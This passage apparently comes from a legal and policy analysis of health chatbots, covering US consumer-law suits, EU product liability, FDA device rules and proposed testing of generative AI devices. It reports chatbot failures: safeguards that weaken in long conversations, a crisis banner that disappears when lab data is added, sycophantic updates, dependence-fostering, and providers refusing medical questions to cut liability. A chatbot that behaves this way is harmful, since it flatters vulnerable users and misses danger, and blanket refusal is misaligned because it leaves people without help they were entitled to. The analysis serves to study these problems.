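The question of whether to warn users is most pressing for long conversations, because OpenAI has acknowledged the problem. On the day the Raines sued, it wrote that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. After that, it could hardly argue that the risk was unknown. A plaintiff could say that OpenAI should have warned users directly, or redesigned the system to check recent messages afresh, however long the conversation. Under deception law, an unqualified claim of safety is harder to defend once the company knows the claim holds mainly for short chats. A provider will miss this failure if it tests its model only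 on single questions.

### Product or service?

Strict liability traditionally applies to products but not to services. It lets a customer hurt by a faulty ladder sue the maker without proving carelessness, whereas a client who gets bad advice from an accountant must prove that the accountant was careless. If ChatGPT is a service, the plaintiffs in *Raine* and the Florida case cannot use strict liability for their claims of defective design and must rely on negligence and statutes.

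ChatGPT resembles a service in that customers pay by subscription, nothing tangible changes hands, and the system composes each answer for one person. But OpenAI supplies the same design to millions of people, who cannot inspect it or negotiate its features. The usual reasons for strict product liability therefore apply, since OpenAI is in the best position to find a fault and can spread the cost of injuries across all its customers. In *Garcia*, the judge treated Character.AI as a product only so far as the claims arose from the app's design.

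Florida calls ChatGPT a "product" in its strict liability counts and an "online service" in its count about children's data, because the federal privacy law behind that count covers online services. The two laws define their terms for different purposes, so one piece of software may satisfy both definitions, even if using both labels may look opportunistic. Florida's trade practices act doesn't require the distinction because it covers any good, service or "thing of value". Free accounts probably count too, since the state argues that users provide their data in exchange.

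### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on deceptive and unfair practices. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children, how they make money from engagement, and what they tell parents. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so they did not accuse any company of breaking the law, nor did they require any company to test its chatbots.

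In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The subpoenas moved the agency closer to enforcement, but they are only demands for information.

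The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act unless the company has also broken a specific rule or an earlier order, but the states can. Florida can fine a company up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. How a court would count violations is uncertain, but if it counted one for each of a million users, the maximum total would be $10 billion.

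### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

In the EU, the new directive (2024/2853) largely settles whether software is a product or a service by treating it as a product however the maker supplies it, including over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after release.

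Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised. A diagnosed depressive relapse would probably qualify, while loneliness or distress after a character's rude reply would not.

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company may then try to rebut the presumption. These rules matter for chatbots because the provider holds most of the evidence, including its test results and records of changes to each model.

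The directive also makes manufacturers responsible for software updates. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A provider whose update made a safe model dangerously sycophantic could not defend itself by showing that the original was safe. The rule encourages providers to manage changes carefully by making them liable for compensation, but it does not prescribe any tests.

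The directive does not treat information itself as a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that bad advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. It rejected the claim of a reader who had left grated horseradish on her skin for hours, as a health column advised, when the columnist had meant minutes. Providers will probably compare a chatbot's wrong answer to that column. Claimants can reply that a newspaper only carries advice, while a chatbot generates it, so a dangerous answer may reveal a fault in the software.

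### Broad reach, late answers

Consumer law's main strength is that providers can hardly avoid it. It covers both general-purpose chatbots and companions, whatever purpose the provider states, and a disclaimer in the terms of use does not exempt a product. As EPIC, a US privacy group, puts it, "No law has an AI exemption." Consumer law can also apply to most of the eight duties, including those on manipulation and testing. Florida, for instance, alleges that releasing ChatGPT without adequate safety testing was itself an unfair practice. Consumer law largely does not cover equal access and continuity.

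The weakness of treating chatbots as consumer software is that providers rarely learn in advance what they must do. A state can sue over a misleading claim before anyone is hurt, but nobody knows how much testing is adequate until a court rules or the parties settle, and by then the provider may have replaced the model several times. Nine state courts may also give different answers. When Meta settled claims by nearly every state for $18 billion in August 2026, it agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, but Levy notes that the terms did not bind its competitors. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, suggests that Florida's suit may give other plaintiffs a model to follow and show lawmakers which problems to address by statute. Legislators could then use the harms identified in court to write clearer duties.

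Deception law can also discourage openness. Florida quotes OpenAI's published safety commitments against it, so a cautious lawyer might advise the next company to publish fewer, leaving researchers and customers knowing less about its models. Unfairness and product liability law limit this incentive, because a company can be liable under them without having promised anything.

### Dana and her provider's promises

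Consumer law covers Dana's chatbot whether it is treated as a friend or a medical adviser. Suppose the chatbot tells her that stopping her antidepressant is safe, and she relapses. If the provider advertised the chatbot as a reliable guide to health and did not mention its errors, her state's attorney general could call the advertising deceptive. The claims about children would not apply to her because she is 19. In Arkansas, her depression might still increase the penalty, because the state seeks an extra $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person.

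Her own claim for compensation would be harder. She had already stopped the medication when she asked, so the chatbot did not cause that decision. She would have to show that a better reply would have sent her to a pharmacist or prescriber in time. Her lawyers could point to the months of conversation and any evidence that the provider knew its safeguards weakened over months of use. In the EU, a court could order the provider to hand over that evidence and could treat her diagnosed relapse as harm that qualifies for compensation. The provider would probably cite the horseradish case in its defence.

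The provider can reduce its risk by testing long conversations and building a good way for users to reach human help. Refusing every question about medication would also reduce its risk and would cost less. Dana would then get no answer that night, and she would have little to sue for unless she came to serious harm and could trace it to the refusal.

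## ChatGPT Health: a health chatbot offered outside medical device law

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced a separate space within ChatGPT for questions about health. Users can connect it to their medical records and to apps such as Apple Health, and the model draws on that information when it answers. In its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI suggested using the space to understand test results, prepare for appointments and compare insurance plans. The company estimated that over 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. It also said the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

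That sentence has legal consequences because whether a product is a medical device under US law depends on its intended use. If ChatGPT Health is not a device, OpenAI is accountable for it mainly under the consumer law that the states are already using against the company.

OpenAI first offered ChatGPT Health to a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. By the time it made the product widely available, more than 300 million people were asking health questions each week, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI's executives repeated the disclaimer.

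### How the FDA can prove intended use

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing "disease or other conditions", or for curing, easing, treating or preventing disease. An article meant to affect the structure or any function of the body is also a device. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition, including some wellness software and some software that advises clinicians.

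Intent here means objective intent, which the FDA can infer from a company's conduct regardless of its private aims. Under the rule in the eCFR, the agency can consider claims, design, and whether the company knows that people use the product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises. Under a narrow exception, that knowledge alone does not establish intent when health care providers put a device already lawfully on the market to a new use. ChatGPT Health does not have that status, and its users are consumers.

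A disclaimer is therefore evidence of intent, but not conclusive evidence. When the FDA revised the rule, it explained in the Federal Register (2021) that if a company's own claims decided the question, the company could escape regulation by leaving out medical claims or making false ones. It cited a shop in Minnesota that sold synthetic marijuana as incense, labeled "not for human consumption". The shop knew customers bought it as a drug, and a jury convicted the defendants of distributing misbranded drugs. In another case, a glove manufacturer denied that it intended its gloves for medical procedures, but its only customer bought them solely for medical use.

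Those were easier cases than ChatGPT Health. The incense had little purpose except as a drug, while a health chatbot has many uses that nobody would call diagnosis. The Supreme Court has also left some doubt about the FDA's approach. In a 2000 tobacco case, four dissenting justices pointed out that the statute says "intended", not "claimed", but the majority declined to decide whether evidence beyond promotional claims was enough to show intended use. Lower courts have repeatedly accepted such evidence.

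OpenAI's account of the product may be better evidence than its users' habits. OpenAI says more than 260 physicians gave feedback on the model's answers over 600,000 times, and their work shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". It tests the model on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The criteria give credit for sending people to appropriate care. Judging how urgently someone needs a doctor is triage, and triage is at least close to diagnosis. OpenAI could reply that telling people to see a doctor supports medical care and does not replace it.

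OpenAI's work to make the model safer in an emergency also suggests that it expects people to rely on the model in one. A provider that wants to stay outside medical device law might therefore do less of this work, or stop publishing it.

### The two guidances of 6 January 2026

The day before OpenAI's announcement, the FDA revised two guidance documents, one on wellness products and one on clinical decision support (software that helps with medical decisions). The commissioner, Marty Makary, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not ask for public comments first, and *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes this as unusual for changes of this size. Even so, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (Covington, 2026) concludes that the decision support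 guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental move towards deregulation. Both guidance documents describe how the FDA interprets the law and when it plans to enforce it, and neither is binding.

Under the wellness guidance, FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a product must pass two tests. Its maker must intend it only for general wellness, and it must present a low risk to safety. The first test allows two kinds of claim:

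- The maker may offer help with general health, such as sleep, weight, stress or self-esteem, without mentioning any disease.
- The maker may say that a healthy habit "may help to reduce the risk of" a chronic disease, or "may help living well with" it, if medical opinion generally accepts the connection.

An app can therefore track sleep and exercise to help people live well with anxiety, but its maker cannot claim that it treats an anxiety disorder. Some of this software falls outside the legal definition of a device. For other low-risk products, the FDA does not plan to check whether they are devices or enforce the device rules against them. It adds that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

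The risk test suits physical products better than chatbots. It excludes products that pierce the skin, sit inside the body or use technology that could be dangerous without specific controls. The FDA's examples of excessive risk are physical: sunlamps, implants, lasers, electrical stimulation of the brain and drawing blood. A chatbot sold for stress relief might pass even if it fostered dependence or flattered its users into bad decisions, because the test does not clearly address those harms.

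The exemption for decision support has four criteria, and software must meet all of them. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on 29 January with a minor correction, sets them out as follows:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a continuous stream of glucose readings.
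2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

A chatbot for patients fits the exemption badly because of the last two criteria. Congress exempted advice that a trained person would check before anyone acted on it. The FDA worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, and treats software for urgent decisions as failing the fourth criterion because the clinician has no time to check the advice. A patient usually lacks both the time and the training. The FDA therefore says that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers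 meets the definition of a device.

At a public briefing in March, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that a tool built on a large language model could meet the fourth criterion if it let a clinician review its reasoning properly. But he said that software in an ultrasound device operated by a patient would fail the third criterion if it made recommendations to the patient.

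The January revision also relaxed enforcement for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Patient chatbots don't qualify, because the software must still meet the other requirements, including that its user be a professional.

### Sleep, a lab result and an antidepressant

The tests apply to a product's functions, not to single replies, but three replies to Dana show where the boundaries lie. Suppose her provider added a health feature like OpenAI's and she connected her medical records to it.

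| Reply to Dana | General wellness | Decision support exemption | Likely status if the provider intends this function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a regular bedtime and drink less coffee | Passes | Not needed | Outside FDA oversight |
| What a slightly low potassium result means | Doubtful, and fails if the reply suggests a diagnosis | Fails, because Dana is not a professional | Uncertain, depending on how far the reply goes beyond explanation |
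| Whether it is safe to stop an antidepressant | Fails | Fails | Medical device |

Sleep management is one of the FDA's standard examples of wellness, so the first reply is easy to classify. It would be harder to classify if the provider advertised the bedtime routine as a treatment for insomnia or depression.

The lab result is the least certain case. For decision support, the FDA counts a single result such as a potassium level as ordinary medical information, so the function meets the first two criteria. Explaining the result might be exempt if the software gave the explanation to Dana's doctor and showed its sources, but it fails the third criterion when the explanation goes to Dana. Software without the exemption is a device only if the provider intends it for diagnosis, treatment or another purpose in the statute. Telling Dana that her result points to a kidney problem is much closer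 to diagnosis than explaining what potassium does, as a textbook would.

It is unclear how the FDA's wellness guidance applies to a chatbot that explains a blood test. The guidance lists features that disqualify a product from the wellness category, including references to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, and treatment guidance. But the list appears in a passage about wearables that estimate values such as blood pressure, and elsewhere the guidance allows makers to mention chronic diseases.

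Advice about stopping an antidepressant is treatment guidance about a named disease, so it is not general wellness. It also does not qualify for the decision support exemption, as the FDA's examples make clear. The agency considers a calculator that helps a diabetic patient choose an insulin dose to be a device, because the user is not a professional and the decision is urgent. Even software that ranks depression treatments for clinicians is a device if it does not show them the full studies behind the ranking.

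Whether Dana's chatbot is a device still depends on what her provider intends it for. If it is a general-purpose chatbot and the provider makes no medical claims, the FDA has little evidence of a medical purpose beyond the fact that people ask it health questions. The agency would have far more evidence if the provider offered a health feature that reads her prescriptions and promoted it for managing her health. Even if the chatbot is a device, the FDA may not enforce its requirements, because it chooses not to apply them to some low-risk device software.

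The wellness rules could also push a provider towards worse answers. The FDA allows a wearable to tell its user that seeing a professional "may be helpful", as long as the message does not name a condition or call a reading abnormal. That limit is sensible for a wearable, but if a provider trained a chatbot to follow it, Dana would get a vague suggestion to talk to someone, with no mention of withdrawal or relapse.

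### What the models do in tests

Disclaimers matter less when models don't follow them. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025) tested whether two popular models would give the kind of advice that the FDA regulates. Both were told to comply with the FDA's guidance but readily produced device-like decision support across a range of scenarios. An instruction alone was therefore a weak way to keep those models within a legal boundary. However, the study measured the content of the answers, which does not settle what a provider intended. The models are also old by now, and the study was designed to elicit such advice.

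A more recent study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), tested ChatGPT Health itself. It used 60 patient descriptions based on 30 medical scenarios, and varied details such as race, sex and whether a relative played down the symptoms. The model gave 960 responses, each time choosing one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. Three physicians had set the right answers using clinical guidelines.

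ChatGPT Health did best on cases of medium urgency, giving correct answers 93% of the time for patients who should see a doctor within weeks. It sent 65% of the patients who could safely stay at home to a doctor. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended care within 24 to 48 hours, which was too late.

The 52% error rate is alarming, but it covers only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors in these 64 responses. In one answer, the model identified the patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but then gave reasons to discount it. The model made no such errors in a further 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. Pooling the two sets gives an error rate of about 17%, though this also depends on which emergencies the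 researchers chose. The forced choice also kept the model from asking questions or saying what should prompt a faster visit, as it might in a real conversation.

The results on suicide bear more directly on Dana. Ramaswamy and colleagues described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis line banner in all 16 versions that gave only his symptoms and history. When the researchers added normal lab results, the banner disappeared from all 16, although he was in just as much danger. Only four of 14 descriptions of suicidal patients triggered the banner, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for those who did. The written answers still advised the 27-year-old to see a doctor within two days. But the extra medical data seems to have switched off a safeguard, and access to medical records is the product's main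 attraction.

Later models did better on a different test. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models' responses to patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of its responses, compared with 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% for Grok 4.1. In high-risk cases, the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%, respectively. The questions and scoring differed from those in the ChatGPT Health study, so the lower rates do not prove that OpenAI fixed the earlier faults. The differences between models do suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal, but customers cannot easily compare models when nobody has to publish such results.

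### Should actual use decide?

Two Harvard students argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that ChatGPT Health is already a medical device. They reason that OpenAI knows people bring the chatbot their symptoms, and that if the company does not stop them, the missing safeguard is a feature of the design. They add that answers based on a person's own records look more reliable than those on a general medical website and may lead that person to delay seeing a doctor. Ramaswamy and colleagues also think that such products work as triage tools whatever their disclaimers say, and suggest that the products may need safety evaluation before release, as devices do.

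This view has the advantage of matching duties to risk. Premarket review could reveal that a crisis banner disappears when a user adds her lab results, whereas a lawsuit would come after someone had been hurt. The FDA stated in the Federal Register that Congress required review before sale partly because penalties for misleading labels come too late to prevent injuries.

But the students' argument about design is too broad. It would also apply to search engines and encyclopedias, which do not stop people from looking up their symptoms and which few would call medical devices. If failing to block a use showed intent, the safest course for every provider of a general-purpose chatbot would be to have it refuse medical questions, even from people who cannot easily see a doctor. Fierce Healthcare reports that OpenAI's executives made a similar point about access when they released the product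 widely.

Others want less oversight. Jorge Nieva, a physician quoted in *FDA signals softer stance on health devices* (Pratt, 2026), sees no need for the federal government to regulate apps that help people relax or sleep. His view is persuasive for Dana's bedtime but barely applies to her antidepressant. A stronger objection to device regulation is that regulators review a product for particular uses, while a chatbot answers questions about almost anything and changes often. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the FDA can authorise a plan for limited future updates along with the original product. This partly addresses the frequent changes, but the breadth of a chatbot's answers is harder to deal with.

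The FDA could instead focus on functions that a provider deliberately builds and promotes, such as interpreting a user's own records or judging how urgently she needs care, and leave general health questions outside device law. OpenAI's announcement already provides evidence for this approach, and the agency would not have to treat every question the chatbot doesn't block as an intended use. But one model answers both kinds of question in the same words, so Dana could get the same dangerous reply from the unregulated part of the product.

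## The FDA's depression chatbot and the UpDoc clearance: the chatbot as medical device

A provider that sells its chatbot as a treatment for depression is selling a medical device, whatever its disclaimers say. Unless the FDA waives its requirements, the provider needs the agency's permission before any patient uses the product. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records the head of the agency's device centre saying that none of them used generative AI, which composes new text or images, for a mental health condition. The FDA therefore had to make up a hypothetical AI therapist when it asked outside experts how it should judge one.

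### An imaginary prescription

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a case from the 6 November 2025 meeting of the committee, whose members were mostly doctors and researchers. A patient with major depressive disorder has always refused therapy but is willing to try software. The doctor prescribes a large language model chatbot that imitates a conversation with a human therapist, and the patient uses it at home. The label limits the device to adults aged 22 or over who are not already in therapy.

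Members thought such a device could reach people sooner, especially in rural areas, and could spot patients who were getting worse. They also worried that it would miss signs of danger, invent advice, repeat the same bias with every user or make people dependent on it.

Many of the safeguards they suggested rely on people. A clinician should examine the patient before prescribing, partly to rule out physical causes of the symptoms, and the two should agree on a plan in case the symptoms get worse. Developers could also add a one-tap button for emergency help, although a patient in despair may not press it.

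Members wanted clinical trials to measure how patients cope with daily life as well as their scores on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. They also asked for the rate of false negatives, meaning dangerous situations that the device fails to recognise. A provider that had to report that rate could no longer meet its crisis-response duty just by displaying a hotline number.

The committee disliked trials that compare a device with a waiting list, where patients know they are getting nothing. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) describes a stricter design, in which the control group gets a sham version that matches the real device in everything except the treatment. Such a sham is difficult to design for a chatbot, since a friendly conversation with no therapy in it might also make people feel better.

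Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth presented some of the most encouraging evidence. His team's early models, trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective replies, so they trained a new one, Therabot, on dialogues written by experts. In a randomised trial, Therabot's users showed strong improvements in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. But staff monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary, so the result is weak evidence of how a chatbot would perform unsupervised. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the same meeting that no high-quality evidence showed generative AI could deliver mental health treatment.

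The committee wanted the label to state clearly that the chatbot is not a human therapist, describe its limits and warn against overuse. One member, Thomas Maddox, doubted that reminders could overcome automation bias and thought regulators might have to limit what such systems may do. Trainum said that people often ignore frequent alerts. Jacobson replied that patients are expected to bond with a therapy tool, and that a good design directs the bond towards treatment and away from companionship. That aim is sensible, but a regulator would need a way to distinguish the two kinds of bond, which hours of use cannot provide.

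Members wanted the maker to monitor the chatbot after release for declining performance, overuse and harm, and to make information about the patient's use available to the prescriber. A companion app normally has no outside observer comparable to the prescriber.

### Over the counter, self-diagnosing, and for people under 22

The FDA then asked how the committee's views would change if the maker widened the device's use.

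| Version of the device | The committee's view | What members would want |
|---|---|---|
| Over the counter, for people already diagnosed with depression | Possible only for mild cases | Evidence that it works as well as supervised use, a reliable check of the diagnosis, and long-term safety data |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Substantially riskier | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials, and a way to stop or escalate when the device is unsure |
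| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating several conditions linked to sadness | The riskiest version | A very high standard of evidence, several methods of assessment, and years of research |
| For patients aged 21 or under | Much riskier even on prescription, with strong discomfort about use without a clinician | Large paediatric trials, a design for each age group, limits on use, and continuous oversight by clinicians |

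The prescriber matters so much because diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses, judging how severe the depression is and noticing suicidal thoughts. Members did not believe that current AI could do this reliably. They also feared that poorer patients would get chatbots while richer ones kept human therapists.

Speakers disagreed about how strict the FDA should be. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research opposed selling any device for major depression over the counter. She argued that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis, and that patients who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed a warning. Jacobson opposed prescription-only rules and authorisation for one diagnosis at a time, because patients often have several conditions and many people already use general-purpose chatbots for support.

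Zuckerman's rule protects patients who would see a clinician if they could not get the device, but it leads those who would ask ChatGPT instead to use a product that no regulator has reviewed for this purpose. The second group is probably large, because many people cannot find or afford a therapist. That weakens the argument for a strict device category unless other laws cover general-purpose chatbots.

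### Routes to market, UpDoc and Limbic

On 23 December 2025, less than seven weeks after the meeting, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a device that helps people with diabetes manage their insulin. A language model talks to the patient, while a fixed algorithm applies the insulin plan that the patient's doctor has set. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes the design as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside".

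This division limits the harm the model can do. It may misunderstand a patient's glucose reading or explain a dose badly, but it does not decide the dose, and engineers can check the dosing algorithm exhaustively. UpDoc is a weak precedent for an AI therapist because in therapy the conversation is the treatment, and no doctor can write a plan that fixes in advance what a therapist should say to every patient in each session.

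The FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route, which requires a similar device already on the market. If there is none and the risk is low to moderate, a maker can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA creates a class for the new device. The agency may attach special controls to that class, such as clinical data, software testing or particular warnings. The FDA has authorised fewer than twenty digital devices for mental health, none of which use AI, and some of them deliver behavioural therapy alongside a patient's usual care. A chatbot that replaces the therapist differs so much from these that De Novo seems the likelier route.

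TEMPO, a pilot that the FDA announced in December 2025, gives makers of selected digital devices a way to reach patients before authorisation. The agency may refrain from enforcing some requirements, including premarket authorisation, while the makers collect data on how patients fare. Limbic, which makes AI for mental health care, has a product in the pilot, but taking part does not mean that the FDA has authorised the product.

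The FDA does not appear to have authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition since the committee met. MedTech Dive, writing after August 2026, reported more broadly that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". That is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's clearance, unless UpDoc was not yet on sale or the reporter did not count a device that sets doses with a fixed algorithm.

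### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA states that the paper does not specify what evidence companies should submit or address whether existing law would allow the approaches described. Formal policy may be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The main guidance that followed the agency's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices took several years.

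The FDA starts from the premise that nobody can test every input a chatbot might receive. Medical schools examine students, supervise them and then let them practise within limits, without testing them on every patient they will ever meet. The FDA is considering a similar sequence for software.

#### How independent, and how bad if wrong

The agency would judge the risk of each function by how independently the software acts and how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, giving information that directs an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone.

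| Function | What the software does | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the chance of a future heart attack or stroke | Informs without directing | Lower, because it tells nobody what to do |
| Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Gives advice | Low, because a mistake does little harm |
| Advising whether chest pain needs emergency care | Directs an action | High |
| Advising how to adjust long-acting insulin | Directs an action | High |
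| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts | Lower than starting stroke treatment |
| Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts | Very high |

The chest pain example shows why a grid is better than ranking software by autonomy alone. Software that only gives advice can be more dangerous than software that writes a prescription if the advice leads someone having a heart attack to stay home.

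Under the approach the FDA is considering, a line such as "talk to your doctor" would not make a chatbot's answer less directive if the rest of it pushes the user towards an action. Reviewers would look at whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA also asks whether a function should count as riskier when patients use it, because they are less able to spot a mistake. The agency would count both missed and unnecessary escalations as errors, so a chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to hospital.

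Covington points out that the FDA does not say how the grid relates to device Classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

#### Ten things to test

A maker would begin with benchmarking, which means running many prepared tests without patients. The maker would test the finished product, configured as customers will use it, not just the underlying model. Diep's experiment with professional personas shows why.

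Innolitics lists the ten elements from which the FDA would choose those that suit the device. The last column matches them to the eight duties.

| Element | What the tests would probe | Closest duty |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | How soon the model escalates as a situation develops, and whether it reassures too readily | Crisis response |
| Staying within scope | Trick prompts, emotional manipulation and gradual drift into other subjects; over-refusal also fails | Calibrated answers within scope; equal access |
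| Calibration and deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | Calibrated answers within scope |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and patients with special needs | Calibrated answers within scope |
| Gathering information | Whether the model asks follow-up questions or settles on an explanation too soon | Calibrated answers within scope; crisis response |
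| Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values | Calibrated answers within scope |
| Communication | Empathy, coercive language, over-reliance and clarity for people who know little about health | No manipulation; equal access |
| Robustness | Repeated questions, rewordings and long conversations | Testing before release |
| Performance across groups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents and reading levels | Equal access |
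| Acting as an agent | Safe planning, noticing errors in tools, and asking a person before an irreversible step | No close match |

The emotional manipulation listed under scope seems to mean a user pressuring the model to break its limits, since it appears beside trick prompts. Manipulation of the user fits better under communication, where testers would look for coercive language. Those tests would catch a therapy chatbot that tries to make a patient feel guilty for leaving. They might miss one that fosters dependence by agreeing with the patient for months, unless they ran long enough.

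The over-refusal item is the most useful for Dana and people like her. Consumer law gives providers good reason to refuse difficult questions, but under this scheme a device would lose marks for refusing a question it could safely answer, as well as for answering one outside its scope. The robustness item is also well chosen, because it could catch faults like ChatGPT Health's disappearing crisis banner.

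The benchmarks have no separate element for disclosure or continuity. The committee's advice on labelling would cover disclosure, but nothing in the benchmarks addresses what happens to a patient whose device becomes unavailable during treatment.

The graders, even if they are language models, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the company that developed the underlying model. Someone must still set the acceptance criteria that define a pass. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, complains that the FDA does not explain how makers of a product with varying outputs should set the design requirements on which these criteria depend. She also thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do.

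#### Confirming the results with patients

A high benchmark score does not show that real patients will describe their symptoms clearly or understand the answer. The FDA therefore lists five ways to confirm a device's performance, in rising order of rigour and exposure to patients:

1. The maker runs the device on records of real patients' questions or cases.
2. The device works alongside normal care, but nobody treating the patient sees its outputs. This is shadow deployment.
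3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the device's answers in real cases.
5. Researchers follow patients who use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Not every device would need the fifth. Actors would be particularly useful for testing a depression chatbot, because they could safely play a patient who hides a suicide plan for an hour. But only a trial could show whether weeks of conversation relieve depression.

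The FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", a phrase quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). A device with the same error rate as the median clinician could still cause a worse pattern of harm, because different clinicians make different mistakes, while one model may make the same mistake with every patient who phrases a question in a certain way.

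### Less evidence before sale, more checking afterwards

The most disputed question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a chatbot is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. To monitor it, the maker might periodically rerun the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift, a gradual decline in performance as the patients or the software change.

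An Innolitics article, whose author proposed this trade to the FDA in 2024, argues that a trial tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, whereas monitoring continues for as long as people use the product. A trial can also bankrupt a company that has no sales yet. Innolitics is a consultancy that sells help with such submissions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the point about a single version is sound because a chatbot may run on a different model by the time its trial results appear.

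Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, disagreed at the 2025 meeting. He said the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later, and that makers should have to analyse drift before authorisation. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor products that change constantly. Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. She adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices in its guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

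The trade makes more sense for minor failures than for dangerous ones. If a device slowly becomes less helpful with sleep problems, monitoring will reveal it and the maker can fix it with little harm to anyone. If the device encourages a patient's suicidal thinking, the monitoring report will arrive after the harm. Monitoring is still necessary because a trial of a few hundred people may miss rare disasters. But makers can test crisis handling with simulated patients before release, and they should not be allowed to postpone those tests.

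### When another company changes the model

Many device makers will build on another company's model. If that company updates the model, the device may behave differently even though its maker has changed nothing. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users could make a therapy device agree with a depressed patient's worst thoughts about herself.

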